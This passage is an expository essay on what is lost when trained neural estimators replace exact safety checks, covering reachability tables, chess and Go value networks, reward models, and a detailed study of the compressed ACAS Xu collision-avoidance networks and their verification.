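# What Is Lost When a Learned Estimator Replaces an Exact Safety Check

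## Exact checks and the networks that stand in for them

A safety check is a procedure that decides whether a situation is safe. It might decide whether two aircraft on their present courses can still avoid each other, or whether a chatbot's answer would harm a person who acted on it. An *exact check* is a computation that answers such a question correctly for every input it covers, relative to a stated model of the world. Exact checks exist for a fair number of problems, but many of them require far too much computation to run when the answer is needed. Engineers therefore train a neural network on examples of the answers and use the network instead. The network is an *estimator*, a trained function that guesses, with little computation, what the exact check would return.

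The verdict usually depends on a number, such as the smallest distance that will separate the two aircraft, or the result of a board game under perfect play. That number is the *true quantity*, and the *gap* on a given input is the estimate minus the true quantity. Where larger numbers mean safer, a positive gap means the estimate is too optimistic. Measuring the gap on a new input requires the same computation that the estimator is meant to avoid.

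An exact check is exact only under the assumptions of its model. If a collision check assumes that no aircraft turns faster than three degrees a second, its results are not guaranteed for an aircraft that does. An estimator trained on those results inherits the assumption and adds its own errors.

### Three routes to an exact answer

The most thorough approach is to work out in advance whether each possible state is safe. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a standard way of doing this for vehicles and robots. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduces it with an example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. The analyst treats the encounter as a game in which one aircraft steers to keep its distance and the other makes whatever move is worst for the first. The computation starts from the states in which the aircraft are already too close and works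 backward in time to find every state from which the second aircraft could bring them too close, whatever the first does. All other states are safe under the model.

Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, write the version with discrete time steps as a recursion:

V(x, k) = min { ℓ(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d), k + 1) }

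Here x is the state, k the time step, and ℓ(x) the present safety margin, for instance the separation in miles minus five. The aircraft under control chooses u, its adversary chooses d, and the model f gives the next state. At the last time step V equals ℓ. At every earlier step, the value of a state is the smaller of two numbers: the margin now, and the best margin that the controller can still guarantee from the next step on. A state is unsafe when V is zero or less. Working backward from known outcomes in this way is *dynamic programming*, and it yields a table that a computer can consult almost instantly. (On a grid of continuous states the table is exact only up to the grid's resolution. A board game, with its finite list of positions, needs no such allowance.)

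The drawback is the size of the table. For two aircraft at equal altitude and fixed speeds, the state has three dimensions, two for relative position and one for relative heading. With 100 grid points per dimension, the table has a million (100³) entries and fills 8 megabytes at eight bytes each. Adding the difference in altitude, the relative climb rate and the speed of each aircraft brings the state to seven dimensions and the table to 10¹⁴ entries, which fill 800 terabytes. If updating one entry takes a microsecond, a single step backward in time takes one second for the small table and about three years for the large one. Parallel processors help, but an eighth dimension would multiply both storage and computation by another hundred. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) puts the usual limit for grid methods at fewer than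 six dimensions. Robots quickly exceed that limit. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that a mechanical arm has at least two state variables per joint, one for position and one for velocity.

Besides taking up storage, the table has to be replaced when a robot enters an unfamiliar room, because the obstacles are in different places. Recomputing the value function for each newly observed environment takes too much computation, so in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) trains networks offline, which the robot then uses as it drives.

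Exhaustive computation also works for small enough games. Chess tablebases list the result of perfect play for every position with up to a fixed number of pieces. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) contrasts them with ordinary chess engines, which find strong moves in any position but usually offer no absolute guarantee. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (Garrido Merchán, 2026) reports that the compressed solution database for checkers takes up 237 gigabytes and covers 39 trillion positions.

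Search examines only what can follow from the current position, without building a table. If each position offers b legal moves and a game lasts d moves, there are roughly b to the power d possible sequences. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) gives b ≈ 35 and d ≈ 80 for chess, and b ≈ 250 and d ≈ 150 for Go. That makes about 10¹²³ sequences for chess and 10³⁶⁰ for Go. A machine that had examined a billion billion sequences every second since the Big Bang would have examined fewer than 10³⁶. A good search skips many sequences, because one strong reply is enough to refute a bad move, but even if it always tries the best moves first, this only halves the exponent. Programs that prove properties of software or neural networks have a similar problem. They split the possible inputs into cases and rule out a violation in each, and the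 number of cases can grow exponentially.

Many safety questions about AI systems cannot be answered with a table or a search. No formula settles whether a piece of medical advice is sound or whether a change to a program hides a back door. The nearest thing to an exact check is the judgment that competent people would reach with unlimited time and all the relevant information. Calling this exact stretches the word, because nobody can run such a procedure and a long expert review only approximates it. Even that review takes a great deal of labor. If two experts spent three hours each on every decision, a system that makes 100,000 decisions a day would need 600,000 hours of review daily, or 75,000 people working eight hours each. Two careful panels might also permanently disagree about the medical advice, whereas every Go position has a definite result under perfect play, even if nobody will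 ever compute it. When the panels disagree in this way, the true quantity is partly undefined, and so is the gap between it and the estimate.

### How an estimator is built

The usual approach is to sample inputs, label them with the compute-intensive method, train a network on the labels, and then query only the network. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to chess on a large scale.

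They took 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess and extracted about 530 million positions. For every legal move in each of these they asked Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that relies on search, for the probability of winning, and gave it 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion labels and would have occupied a single copy of the engine for some 8,864 days. They then fitted networks of up to 270 million parameters. Fitting means adjusting the parameters θ to make an average loss small. In the simplest form, with inputs x₁ to x_N and labels y₁ to y_N, the loss is

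L(θ) = (1/N) · Σ (f_θ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Ruoss and colleagues used a variant in which they sorted the winning probabilities into 128 bins and trained the network to predict the bin. This training objective is also an average over examples. During play, the network scores each legal move and picks the one with the highest score, without searching further ahead.

The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. In a tournament among programs, it reached 2299, while the engine that had supplied its labels reached 2711. By the usual rating formula, the engine would score about nine points out of ten against the network.

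The training loss is an average, so a low loss does not rule out large errors on a few inputs. A mean squared error of 0.0001 over a million inputs could mean an error of 0.01 on each of them. It could also mean no error on 999,900 inputs and an error of 1, the whole distance between "certainly safe" and "certainly unsafe", on the remaining hundred.

The label also contributes to the gap. Stockfish limited to 50 milliseconds is not an exact check, so the gap includes both the network's departure from Stockfish and Stockfish's departure from the truth. Training addresses only the first. Labels can also lose information that the expensive method had. Stockfish distinguishes a forced mate in three moves from a forced mate in five, but Ruoss and colleagues recorded both as a 100 percent chance of winning. Because their network couldn't tell the two apart, it sometimes switched between winning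 plans and risked a draw in a game it should have won. They had to use Stockfish again for such positions.

None of this is inherent in neural networks. As Garrido Merchán observes, a table with one entry per position is itself a trivial network, and it is exact. Losses arise when a much smaller network has to replace the table. Garrido Merchán had a language model write the weights of small game-playing networks by hand, without any training, and compared them with complete solutions. The networks were perfect in games such as Nim, where a calculation on the current position gives the best move. In two chess endgames, they found the right move 84.9 and 100 percent of the time when a single move decided the outcome, but succeeded in only 0.57 and 9.13 percent of cases over full play. Hand-written networks are a poor guide to the performance of trained ones, but the pattern is still suggestive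 because most safety questions are about consequences many steps away.

When the recursion for the exact answer is known, it can replace the labelling step. Feng and colleagues never compute the full table. They train a network so that its value at each time step matches what the recursion gives from the network's own values at the next step. They start at the final step, where the answer is known. They can handle problems with up to 80 dimensions this way, but an error at a late step can spread backward to all the earlier ones, and much of their method is designed to limit that spread. Designers who do have a table can compress it instead, as they did with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones.

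### Policy networks, value networks and tree search

Go programs are an unusually clear example of dividing work between an estimator and a computationally intensive method. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which defeated a professional player in 2015, used two kinds of network. Given a position, a *policy network* assigns each legal move a probability of being worth playing, and a *value network* estimates how the game will end.

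Ideally, the value network would estimate v*(s), the result from position s under perfect play. Nobody can compute that for a full-sized board, so Silver and colleagues used an approximation they could sample, the average result when their best policy network plays both sides. The value network in turn approximates that average. When they first trained it on all the positions of complete human games, it memorised who had won each game, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. They then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play, and the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. A single query of this network was nearly as accurate as playing the game out many times with the policy network, and used 15,000 times less computation.

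Its successor AlphaZero merged the two into one network with two outputs, a vector of move probabilities **p** and a value v. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained it on games against itself with the loss

l = (z − v)² − π · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value towards z, the game's actual result (1, 0 or −1). The second pulls the move probabilities towards π, the probabilities a search assigned to each move. The third discourages large weights.

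The search that supplies π is *Monte Carlo tree search*. It grows a tree of possible continuations by running many simulations. In each one it walks down from the current position, at every step taking the move a that maximises

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

in the form that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives for AlphaGo Zero, the program between the two. Q is the average value found so far below that move, P the policy network's probability for it, and N the number of earlier visits; the sum runs over all the moves b available in s. A move that looks promising to the policy network gets early attention, and the bonus fades as visits accumulate, leaving Q to decide. On reaching a position outside the tree, the search adds it, asks the network for its value and move probabilities, and updates the averages on the way back up. When time runs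 out, the program prefers the move with the most visits.

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, compared the network to human intuition and the search to deliberation. The two work better together than either does alone. In their experiments with the board game Hex, search guided by a policy network won 97 percent of games against the same search without it, while doubling the unguided search's simulations gave a win rate of only 56 percent. In the chess tournament of Ruoss and colleagues, AlphaZero was rated 1992 with its value network alone and 2470 with 400 simulations of search.

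The comparison to deliberation can mislead, though, because it suggests an independent check on intuition, and the search is only partly independent of the network. It applies the rules of the game exactly and will find a forced loss that lies within its tree, but at the edge of the tree it relies on the same network. If the network misjudges a whole family of positions in the same way, a search that ends among them averages those errors without removing them and carries the mistake back to the root. Monte Carlo tree search approaches perfect play as the number of simulations grows without limit, but no program runs anywhere near that long.

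### Reward models

A *reward model* is a network, trained on human or machine preferences, that takes a request and a response and returns a score. It evaluates an AI system's outputs roughly as a value network evaluates Go positions. Developers use reward models mainly to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, because this training requires far more judgments than people could supply.

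The recipe is the familiar one. Developers sample requests, have a system produce two responses to each, and ask a rater which is better. They then fit the reward model r so that preferred responses score higher. For a request x with preferred response a and rejected response b, a common loss is

−log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

averaged over all the comparisons. After that the network gives its scores without the raters.

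A reward model is presumably meant to estimate how good people would judge a response to be if they had unlimited time, but its labels come from raters who have a few minutes. As with Stockfish, there are two gaps, one between the network and the hurried rater and one between the hurried rater and the considered judgment. More training data of the same sort narrows only the first. Reward models also lack an advantage that value networks have, because the rules of Go decide who won, so every training game supplies one undisputed fact, while a conversation rarely supplies any. Some developers train the network to imitate a slower and more careful overseer instead, which improves the labels, but both gaps remain.

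The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a given request would not change it. A score of 3 therefore has no fixed meaning, and a developer who wants a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" must choose a threshold by some other means.

### False safes and false alarms

An estimator with a threshold can give a *false safe*, a verdict of "safe" on something unsafe, or a *false alarm*, a verdict of "unsafe" on something safe. The table gives invented figures for 100,000 states, of which 10,000 are truly unsafe.

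| | Truly safe | Truly unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Estimator's verdict: safe | 85,500 | 200 (false safes) |
| Estimator's verdict: unsafe | 4,500 (false alarms) | 9,800 |

This estimator is right 95.3 percent of the time, but calling every state safe would be right 90 percent of the time. An exact check would have zeros in both error cells. A *sound check* never gives a false safe verdict within its stated assumptions, so it needs a zero only in the top right cell. A check that calls every state unsafe is sound, but it would raise 90,000 false alarms. Designers want a sound check that still lets most safe states through.

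Some designs are sound for part of the problem. In several of Derajić's networks, the robot first computes its distance to the obstacles directly, and the network can only subtract from that number. A position inside a known obstacle is therefore never classified as safe, however large the network's error, but a position outside it can still be wrongly classified as safe when the robot is moving too fast to stop in time.

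Published error rates should be compared with care because papers divide by different totals. The 200 false safes above are 2 percent of the unsafe states but only 0.23 percent of the states that the estimator classified as safe. *VertexCBF* (2026), a paper on learned safety certificates, divides by the states classified as safe. Feng and colleagues divide by the unsafe states, and they report a rate of 100 percent in a test where two cars have to pass each other at a bottleneck. They ran 100,000 trials, all from starting points that are safe by construction, and counted a start as unsafe if their learned controller failed from it. The controller failed in 286 trials. The network had classified every start as safe, so all 286 unsafe starts counted as errors. Divided by the starts classified as safe, the same failures come to 0.29 percent.

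An average loss such as the squared error also penalizes an estimate 0.3 too high as much as one 0.3 too low. Designers can weight the loss against false safes, and Feng and colleagues do so in the last phase of their training. Even with this weighting, on a 40-dimensional problem for which the true answer is available, their network passed 2.3 percent of the states it should have failed and failed 0.03 percent of those it should have passed.

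### Reporting, choosing and stopping an opponent

The harm done by a gap between the estimate and the exact check depends on how people use the estimate. The simplest use is reporting, where an operator reads the number or an auditor collects a month of them. If the inputs resemble those in the test, the table's rates still apply, and the operator can expect about 200 false safes per 100,000 states. When people need an overall figure, errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

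A planner that chooses the option with the highest estimated score favours options on which the estimator is too optimistic. Suppose it considers 100 plans, all of them unsafe, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of being judged safe. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 percent, and the planner will then take an unsafe plan. An error that is the same for every option does not affect the choice, though it would make a reported estimate wrong.

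An estimate may also have to stop an opponent who wants an unsafe input to pass and can try many. Error rates hardly matter against an opponent who can find one unsafe input that the estimate marks as safe and use it again. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an adversary trained to look for blunders by KataGo, a Go program that plays far above human level. KataGo lost more than 97 percent of its games to this adversary, which most amateurs can beat.

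## A collision-avoidance table compressed into neural networks

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones, is one of the few cases in which engineers had a complete table of answers, trained networks to replace it, and could compare the two entry by entry. It belongs to ACAS X, a family of systems that detect impending collisions between aircraft and recommend manoeuvres. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that these systems are the last layer of protection, after flight planning and air traffic control, and that they act mostly in the final minute before a possible collision. The version for airliners recommends climbing or descending. Drones often climb too slowly for that to be enough, so ACAS Xu also recommends turns, and the table discussed here is the one for turns.

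### From hundreds of gigabytes to 2.4 megabytes

Once a second, the system chooses one of five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no avoiding turn), a weak turn to the left or right at 1.5 degrees a second, or a strong turn to either side at 3 degrees a second. The choice depends on seven quantities. Five describe the encounter as seen from above: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the *intruder*), its heading relative to the drone's, and the speeds of both aircraft. The other two are the previous advisory, which is included to reduce switching back and forth, and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation.

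The designers computed the table by dynamic programming, but not with the worst-case recursion of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. They modelled the encounter as a *Markov decision process*, in which chance takes the place of the adversary. In its general form the recursion is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Here Q(s, a) is the score of advisory a in state s, and r(s, a) is the immediate reward, which is strongly negative for a near collision and mildly negative for a needless alert. P is the probability that state s′ comes next, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The best advisory is the one with the highest score. Even if every entry is correct, the table is not a sound check in the sense used here, because each score is an expected value that trades collisions against nuisance alerts.

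The raw result of this computation takes up hundreds of gigabytes. The designers reduced it by a factor of 180, to 120 million states, by removing states in regions where the scores vary smoothly. At five four-byte scores per state, the reduced table takes up 2.4 gigabytes. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, wanted a version under 120 megabytes that would run on older certified hardware. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the memory needed for the reduced table at 4 gigabytes or more, and the memory of a current flight management computer at 512 megabytes.

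Simple approximations did badly. A linear formula had a typical error of 17.9 points, about the standard deviation of the scores, so it was little better than guessing the average score every time. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes chose the wrong advisory in more than 6 percent of states. A network with six hidden layers and about 600,000 parameters did much better and took up 2.4 megabytes, a thousandth of the table's size. But it took 50 times as long to run as a table lookup, so Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. Only one of the 45 runs for any given state, which brought the running time back to that of a table lookup.

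### A small average error and many wrong turns

Julian and colleagues first trained the large network with ordinary squared error. Its scores were accurate on average, but where the table called for a turn, the network chose the same turn only 72 to 74 percent of the time. In many states the best and second-best advisories have almost the same score, and squared error does not measure whether the network ranks them in the right order.

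An invented example shows how loosely score errors and wrong decisions are connected.

| State | Advisory | Table's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Weak right | −1.000 | −1.015 |
| A | Clear of conflict | −1.020 | −1.005 |
| B | Strong left | −3 | 2 |
| B | Clear of conflict | −18 | −13 |

Suppose that in state A the network matches the table exactly on the other three scores, which are all much lower. Its mean squared error over the five advisories is then 0.00009, yet it recommends no turn where the table recommends a right turn. Suppose that in state B all five of the network's scores are 5 points too high. The mean squared error is then 25, nearly 280,000 times as large, but the network still gives the same advisory as the table.

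More generally, if no score is wrong by more than ε, the network must choose the same advisory as the table wherever the table's best advisory leads the next best by more than 2ε. Where the lead is smaller, the network may choose a different advisory.

Mistakes between closely scored advisories can still matter. In state A, the network's choice is only 0.02 points worse than the best advisory by the table's scores, but those scores hold only if the best advisories follow from the next second on. If the network makes the same kind of mistake every second, the small losses add up, and the aircraft may turn too late.

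Training the network to predict only the best advisory would have avoided the problem, but the system needs the scores. Its sensors are imperfect, so it works with several possible states sᵢ, gives each a weight bᵢ, and chooses the advisory with the highest weighted score Σ bᵢ · Q(sᵢ, a). With several intruders nearby, it also combines the scores from each of them. Julian and colleagues therefore kept the squared error and made it asymmetric. If e is the network's score minus the table's, the loss for each advisory is w · e², with

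- w = 4c if the advisory is the best one and e is negative,
- w = c if the advisory is not the best one and e is positive,
- w = 1 otherwise,

for some c greater than 1. The factor of 4 compensates for there being four other advisories for every best one. In state A, both errors are of the heavily weighted kind, and with c = 10 the loss would be 25 times its former size. Had the network erred by the same amounts in the opposite directions, the loss would not have grown at all. Training thus pushes the remaining errors towards the side on which they leave the decision alone.

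With this loss, the network kept 90 to 94 percent of the turn advisories. Over all 120 million states, its scores had a root-mean-square error of 0.923 points against a standard deviation of about 17.9, so it reproduced about 99.7 percent of the variance. It still chose the wrong advisory in 2.02 percent of the states, or about 2.4 million.

Neither figure limits the worst-case error, and Julian and colleagues found a place where large errors clustered. Once an alert has begun, the table subtracts a penalty from the score for "clear of conflict" whenever the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other if both kept flying straight. The score therefore drops abruptly by about 15 points at the edge of that region. A small network represents a continuous function, so it fits this jump poorly, and training it to do so made its scores worse elsewhere. Julian and colleagues fixed this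 by removing the penalty from the training data and computing it separately in flight with a short formula.

An overall rate of wrong decisions also doesn't show where they occur. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the publicly available ACAS Xu networks with the tables, separating the states that call for a turn from those that do not. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 percent of the "clear of conflict" states but in only 57 to 70 percent of the others. "Clear of conflict" covers most of the state space in large uniform blocks, whereas the turns occupy narrow regions with complicated borders. Some of the disagreement may instead arise because the networks learned from a different version of the tables. Boniol and colleagues used five tables of nearly 90 million states each, while Julian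 and colleagues describe a table of 120 million.

### Simulated encounters

In simulation the large network was slightly safer than the table, so not every departure from the table is a loss. Julian and colleagues ran 1.5 million encounters with varied geometry and sensor noise. Near collisions occurred in 1.546 of every 10,000 encounters with the table and 1.272 with the network, or about 232 cases against 191. The network also alerted less often (in 53 percent of encounters, against 55) and reversed its advice less often.

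They attribute the improvement to smoothing. A real encounter seldom coincides with a grid point, so the table-based system uses the entry for the nearest one, and its advice changes in steps as the aircraft move from one cell to the next. The network's output varies smoothly between grid points. In one of their examples, the network alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided a near collision. The explanation is plausible, but individual encounters are weak evidence for it. Comparing the network with a table that interpolates smoothly would have been a better test.

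Julian and colleagues compared the 45 small networks with a revised version of the table across 10 million encounters. The networks were less safe at first and matched the table's level of safety only after two corrections.

| | Near collisions per 10 million encounters | Encounters with a reversed turn |
|---|---|---|
| Revised table | 1,472 | 2.70% |
| 45 networks, first version | 1,846 | 4.75% |
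| Penalty computed separately | 1,564 | 4.35% |
| Later adjustments included in training | 1,451 | 3.14% |

The last correction dealt with a side effect of the asymmetric loss. Designers tune the finished system by adding small penalties to the table's scores, for instance to keep it from ending a strong turn too early. Because the loss had widened the gap between the best advisory's score and the others, these penalties no longer affected the network's decisions the way they affected the table's. Julian and colleagues solved this by applying the penalties during training, before determining which advisory was best.

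A difference of 21 near collisions in 10 million encounters is negligible, so by this measure the final networks are as safe as the table. But the networks could produce the same total by failing in almost exactly the encounters where the table fails, or by avoiding all of those and failing in 1,451 others.

### What Reluplex proved about single outputs

Simulation tests only the encounters that someone runs, but a network accepts infinitely many inputs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced Reluplex, a program that can prove a statement about every input in a region, including those between the grid points. They applied it to a prototype set of 45 ACAS Xu networks with 300 hidden units each.

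Every hidden unit computes max(0, x), so it either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. Once each unit is assigned one of these two cases, the network reduces to linear equations, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, can determine whether any input breaks a given rule. Trying every combination for 300 units would mean checking 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex instead lets units temporarily violate their equation, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits the problem into two cases only after repairing the same unit several times, so many units never need a split. If the search ends without finding an input that breaks the rule, the rule holds throughout the region.

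Katz, Barrett and colleagues tested ten such rules.

| Rule | Networks tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| With a distant and much slower intruder, the score of "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| With the intruder directly ahead, the network never outputs "clear of conflict" (two rules) | 42 each | Proved for all |
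| Rules for specific regions, such as "strong right" for a near intruder approaching from the left (six rules) | 1 each | 4 proved, 1 violated, 1 out of time |

They judged the 35 violations acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. The single violation in the last row was a real error. With a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the previous advisory, the network should either continue that turn or end it, but Reluplex found an input for which it did neither and contradicted the table. Checking the first rule alone took more than four and a half days of computing time. The proofs are also not completely certain, because the program uses floating-point arithmetic and its safeguards do not fully rule out rounding errors.

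Boniol and colleagues later tested the same ten rules on an exact copy of the tables and found that four of them fail on at least one table. They conclude that rules proved for the networks do not hold for the logic that the networks imitate. But the two studies conflict less than this suggests. Of the four rules, Reluplex had timed out on one, found another violated by most networks, and proved a third for only one network. The fourth concerns the size of a score, which the copy does not store, so Boniol and colleagues cannot have tested it in its original form. The table obeys the rule that exposed the network's error, so the two studies are consistent on that rule. Their results do raise the question of whether such a system should be verified against the table or against the rules that experts expect it to follow.

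Even a complete set of proved rules would not show that the drone avoids collisions. Each rule concerns one output for one input, while an encounter of a minute involves sixty outputs, each of which affects the situation in which the next one arises. If N is the network's choice and F the motion of the two aircraft over one second, then

aₜ = N(sₜ, aₜ₋₁) and sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, aₜ)

and safety means that no permitted starting state ever leads to a state sₜ in which the aircraft are too close. A network could satisfy the rule about an intruder directly ahead by turning left and right in alternate seconds, and fly straight into it. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, make the same point: proving rules about single outputs does not guarantee that the system works. What is needed is a *closed-loop* analysis, which covers the controller together with the aircraft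 it steers over time.

### Searching backward from collisions

Lopez, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Neural network verification methods for closed-loop acas xu properties*, proposed a set of closed-loop test problems for these networks, arguing that regulators cannot certify such an approximation without exhaustive verification. The obvious method starts from a set of initial states and computes everything that can follow. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) reports such an analysis, which ran for about 12 days and proved ACAS Xu safe for 90.3 percent of the initial states it considered. The remaining 9.7 percent are undecided. Forward methods enclose the possible positions in regions that are somewhat too large, so contact between such a region and the danger zone does not prove that a collision can happen.

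Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, started their search from the collisions. They call a state unsafe if the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation. An encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the range at which the system is active. The drone may fly at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200.

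1. Divide all unsafe states into small cells according to position, speeds, heading, previous advisory and whether the aircraft are changing altitude relative to each other. With steps of 500 feet, 100 feet a second and 1.5 degrees, this gives 1,267,200 cells.
2. Take a cell and run the motion of the aircraft backward by one second. At constant speed and turn rate, that motion is a linear map with an exact inverse, so no approximation error builds up.
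3. Round the resulting earlier states to a grid and run the network on each grid point. Keep only the points at which the network really would have issued the advisory that leads into the cell. Do this for each of the five advisories that could have come before, because the previous advisory determines which network is in use.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no states are left, in which case no encounter can end in that cell, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, in which case there is a path from a permitted start to a near collision.
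5. Replay any such path with the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft still come too close, the path is a genuine counterexample. If they do not, make the grid finer and search again.

Rounding makes the search feasible. A network that receives only rounded inputs has a finite number of possible inputs, as a table does, so a computer can try them all regardless of how the network works inside. If the search runs out of earlier states for every cell, that proves the rounded system safe. Bak and Tran also showed that refining the grid will eventually yield either such a proof or an example of a collision in the original system.

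They assumed that the intruder flies straight, that both aircraft keep a constant speed, and that the drone has perfect sensors and carries out each advisory exactly and immediately. These assumptions all favour the system. When Sheikhi and Bak drew all the starting values at random, near collisions were 50 to 75 times as frequent with an intruder that held a steady turn as with one that flew straight. In some narrower tests, where some of the values were fixed, certain turns made near collisions rarer. A proof of safety under the favourable assumptions would be only a first step towards showing that the system is safe in practice. A collision under the same assumptions is more informative, because neither sensor noise nor a slow response could have caused it.

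The search usually found counterexamples in less than a minute. In the most troubling one, the drone flies at 114 feet a second and the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100. If both flew straight, they would pass more than 4,000 feet apart, according to a calculation from Bak and Tran's starting values. But when they are about 54,500 feet apart, the network recommends a weak right turn, and it keeps recommending right turns for the rest of the encounter. Following this advice, the drone turns almost 90 degrees, back into the intruder's path, and 54 seconds after the first advisory the two nearly collide, passing within 254 feet of each other.

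Bak and Tran point out that the usual measure of such systems can hide cases like this one. Evaluators compare the number of near collisions with and without the system in many simulated encounters. If the system reduces them from 800 to 100, it counts as a great success, even if the system caused 20 of the remaining 100.

In another counterexample, the intruder flies at only 390 feet a second, and the advice switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near collision, just as the intruder's direction crosses the line directly behind the drone. There the angle jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, so one of the network's inputs moves from one end of its range to the other even though the physical situation has hardly changed. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the failure. Christensen and colleagues suspect that it also causes many of the errors in their own networks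 for a simplified version of the system, and they suggest replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which do not jump.

Many of the failures involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next limited the drone to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet a second. With a finer grid, they proved the rounded system safe in this range by checking 3.7 million cells in about 32 minutes. The result is narrow, since the range corresponds to roughly 590 to 710 knots, faster than airliners cruise and far faster than most drones fly. The proof also covers the system only if it flies with the rounding built in, and the original networks might still fail in the same range. Finally, the proof considers the aircraft's positions only once a second, and two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet a second could cross the entire 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks. Just below the range, at 964 feet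 a second, the search found another near collision in the original system, with a minimum distance just under the 500-foot limit.

Bak and Tran also tested random simulation under the same assumptions. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations each, drawing the starting states uniformly from the whole operating range. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained 17.07 unsafe paths on average. When they were changing altitude relative to each other, the average was 0.07, so about 93 batches in 100 would contain none. The search also reached cases that the simulations missed.

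| | All 150 million simulations | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest drone in an unsafe path, same altitude | 452 ft/s | 882 ft/s |
| Fastest drone in an unsafe path, changing altitude | 343 ft/s | 964 ft/s |
| Slowest intruder in an unsafe path, same altitude | 928 ft/s | 390 ft/s |

These frequencies are much lower than the one or two near collisions per 10,000 encounters that Julian and colleagues report, but the figures are not comparable. Their study included sensor noise and drew encounters from models of how aircraft manoeuvre, whereas most starting states drawn uniformly from the whole range never bring the aircraft near each other. A drone's chance of a near collision in service depends on the encounters it meets, so neither figure measures it.

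### The prototype and the table behind it

Bak and Tran studied an early prototype, so the collisions they found are not evidence about the version of ACAS Xu that regulators accepted. The collisions also do not show that compression was the cause, because Bak and Tran did not replay them with the original table. In one case, the network recommends a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, and the slow drone still cannot get away. A table with the same range could not have warned any earlier, although it might have recommended a better sequence of turns. The failure at the ±180-degree line looks more like a fault of the network, since adjacent entries in a table can differ without affecting the others. Running both encounters with the table would show whether compression was the cause.

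The table itself had about 232 near collisions in the first 1.5 million simulated encounters. It also depends on a probability model of how aircraft behave, a grid that its designers thinned out 180-fold, and a rule that gives every state the advice of the nearest grid point. But it contains a finite number of decisions, so engineers can check each one.

Boniol and colleagues compressed the tables without error. They wrote each state as a string of 30 bits and built a *binary decision diagram*, a branching structure that reads the bits one by one and merges all branches that lead to the same results. Neighbouring states mostly share the same advisory, so many branches merge. Each table shrank from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8, and a comparison with every entry confirmed that no decision had changed. All five together take about 12 megabytes, a tenth of what Julian and colleagues were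 aiming for. Christensen and colleagues instead keep the networks and add a lookup table of the states where the networks err. The diagrams discard the scores, which the system needs to weigh several intruders against one another, but for a single intruder, the shortage of memory did not make it necessary to accept wrong decisions.

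## Losing the guarantee that errors fall on the safe side

Most approximations are less exact than the decision diagrams that Boniol and colleagues built from the ACAS Xu tables, but an approximation can be wrong almost everywhere and still be safe if all its errors are on the safe side. A robot that treats every obstacle as ten centimetres wider than it is will make some needless detours, but this error will never cause a collision. Ordinary training does not keep errors on one side, because squared error penalizes errors equally in both directions.

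### Admissible heuristics

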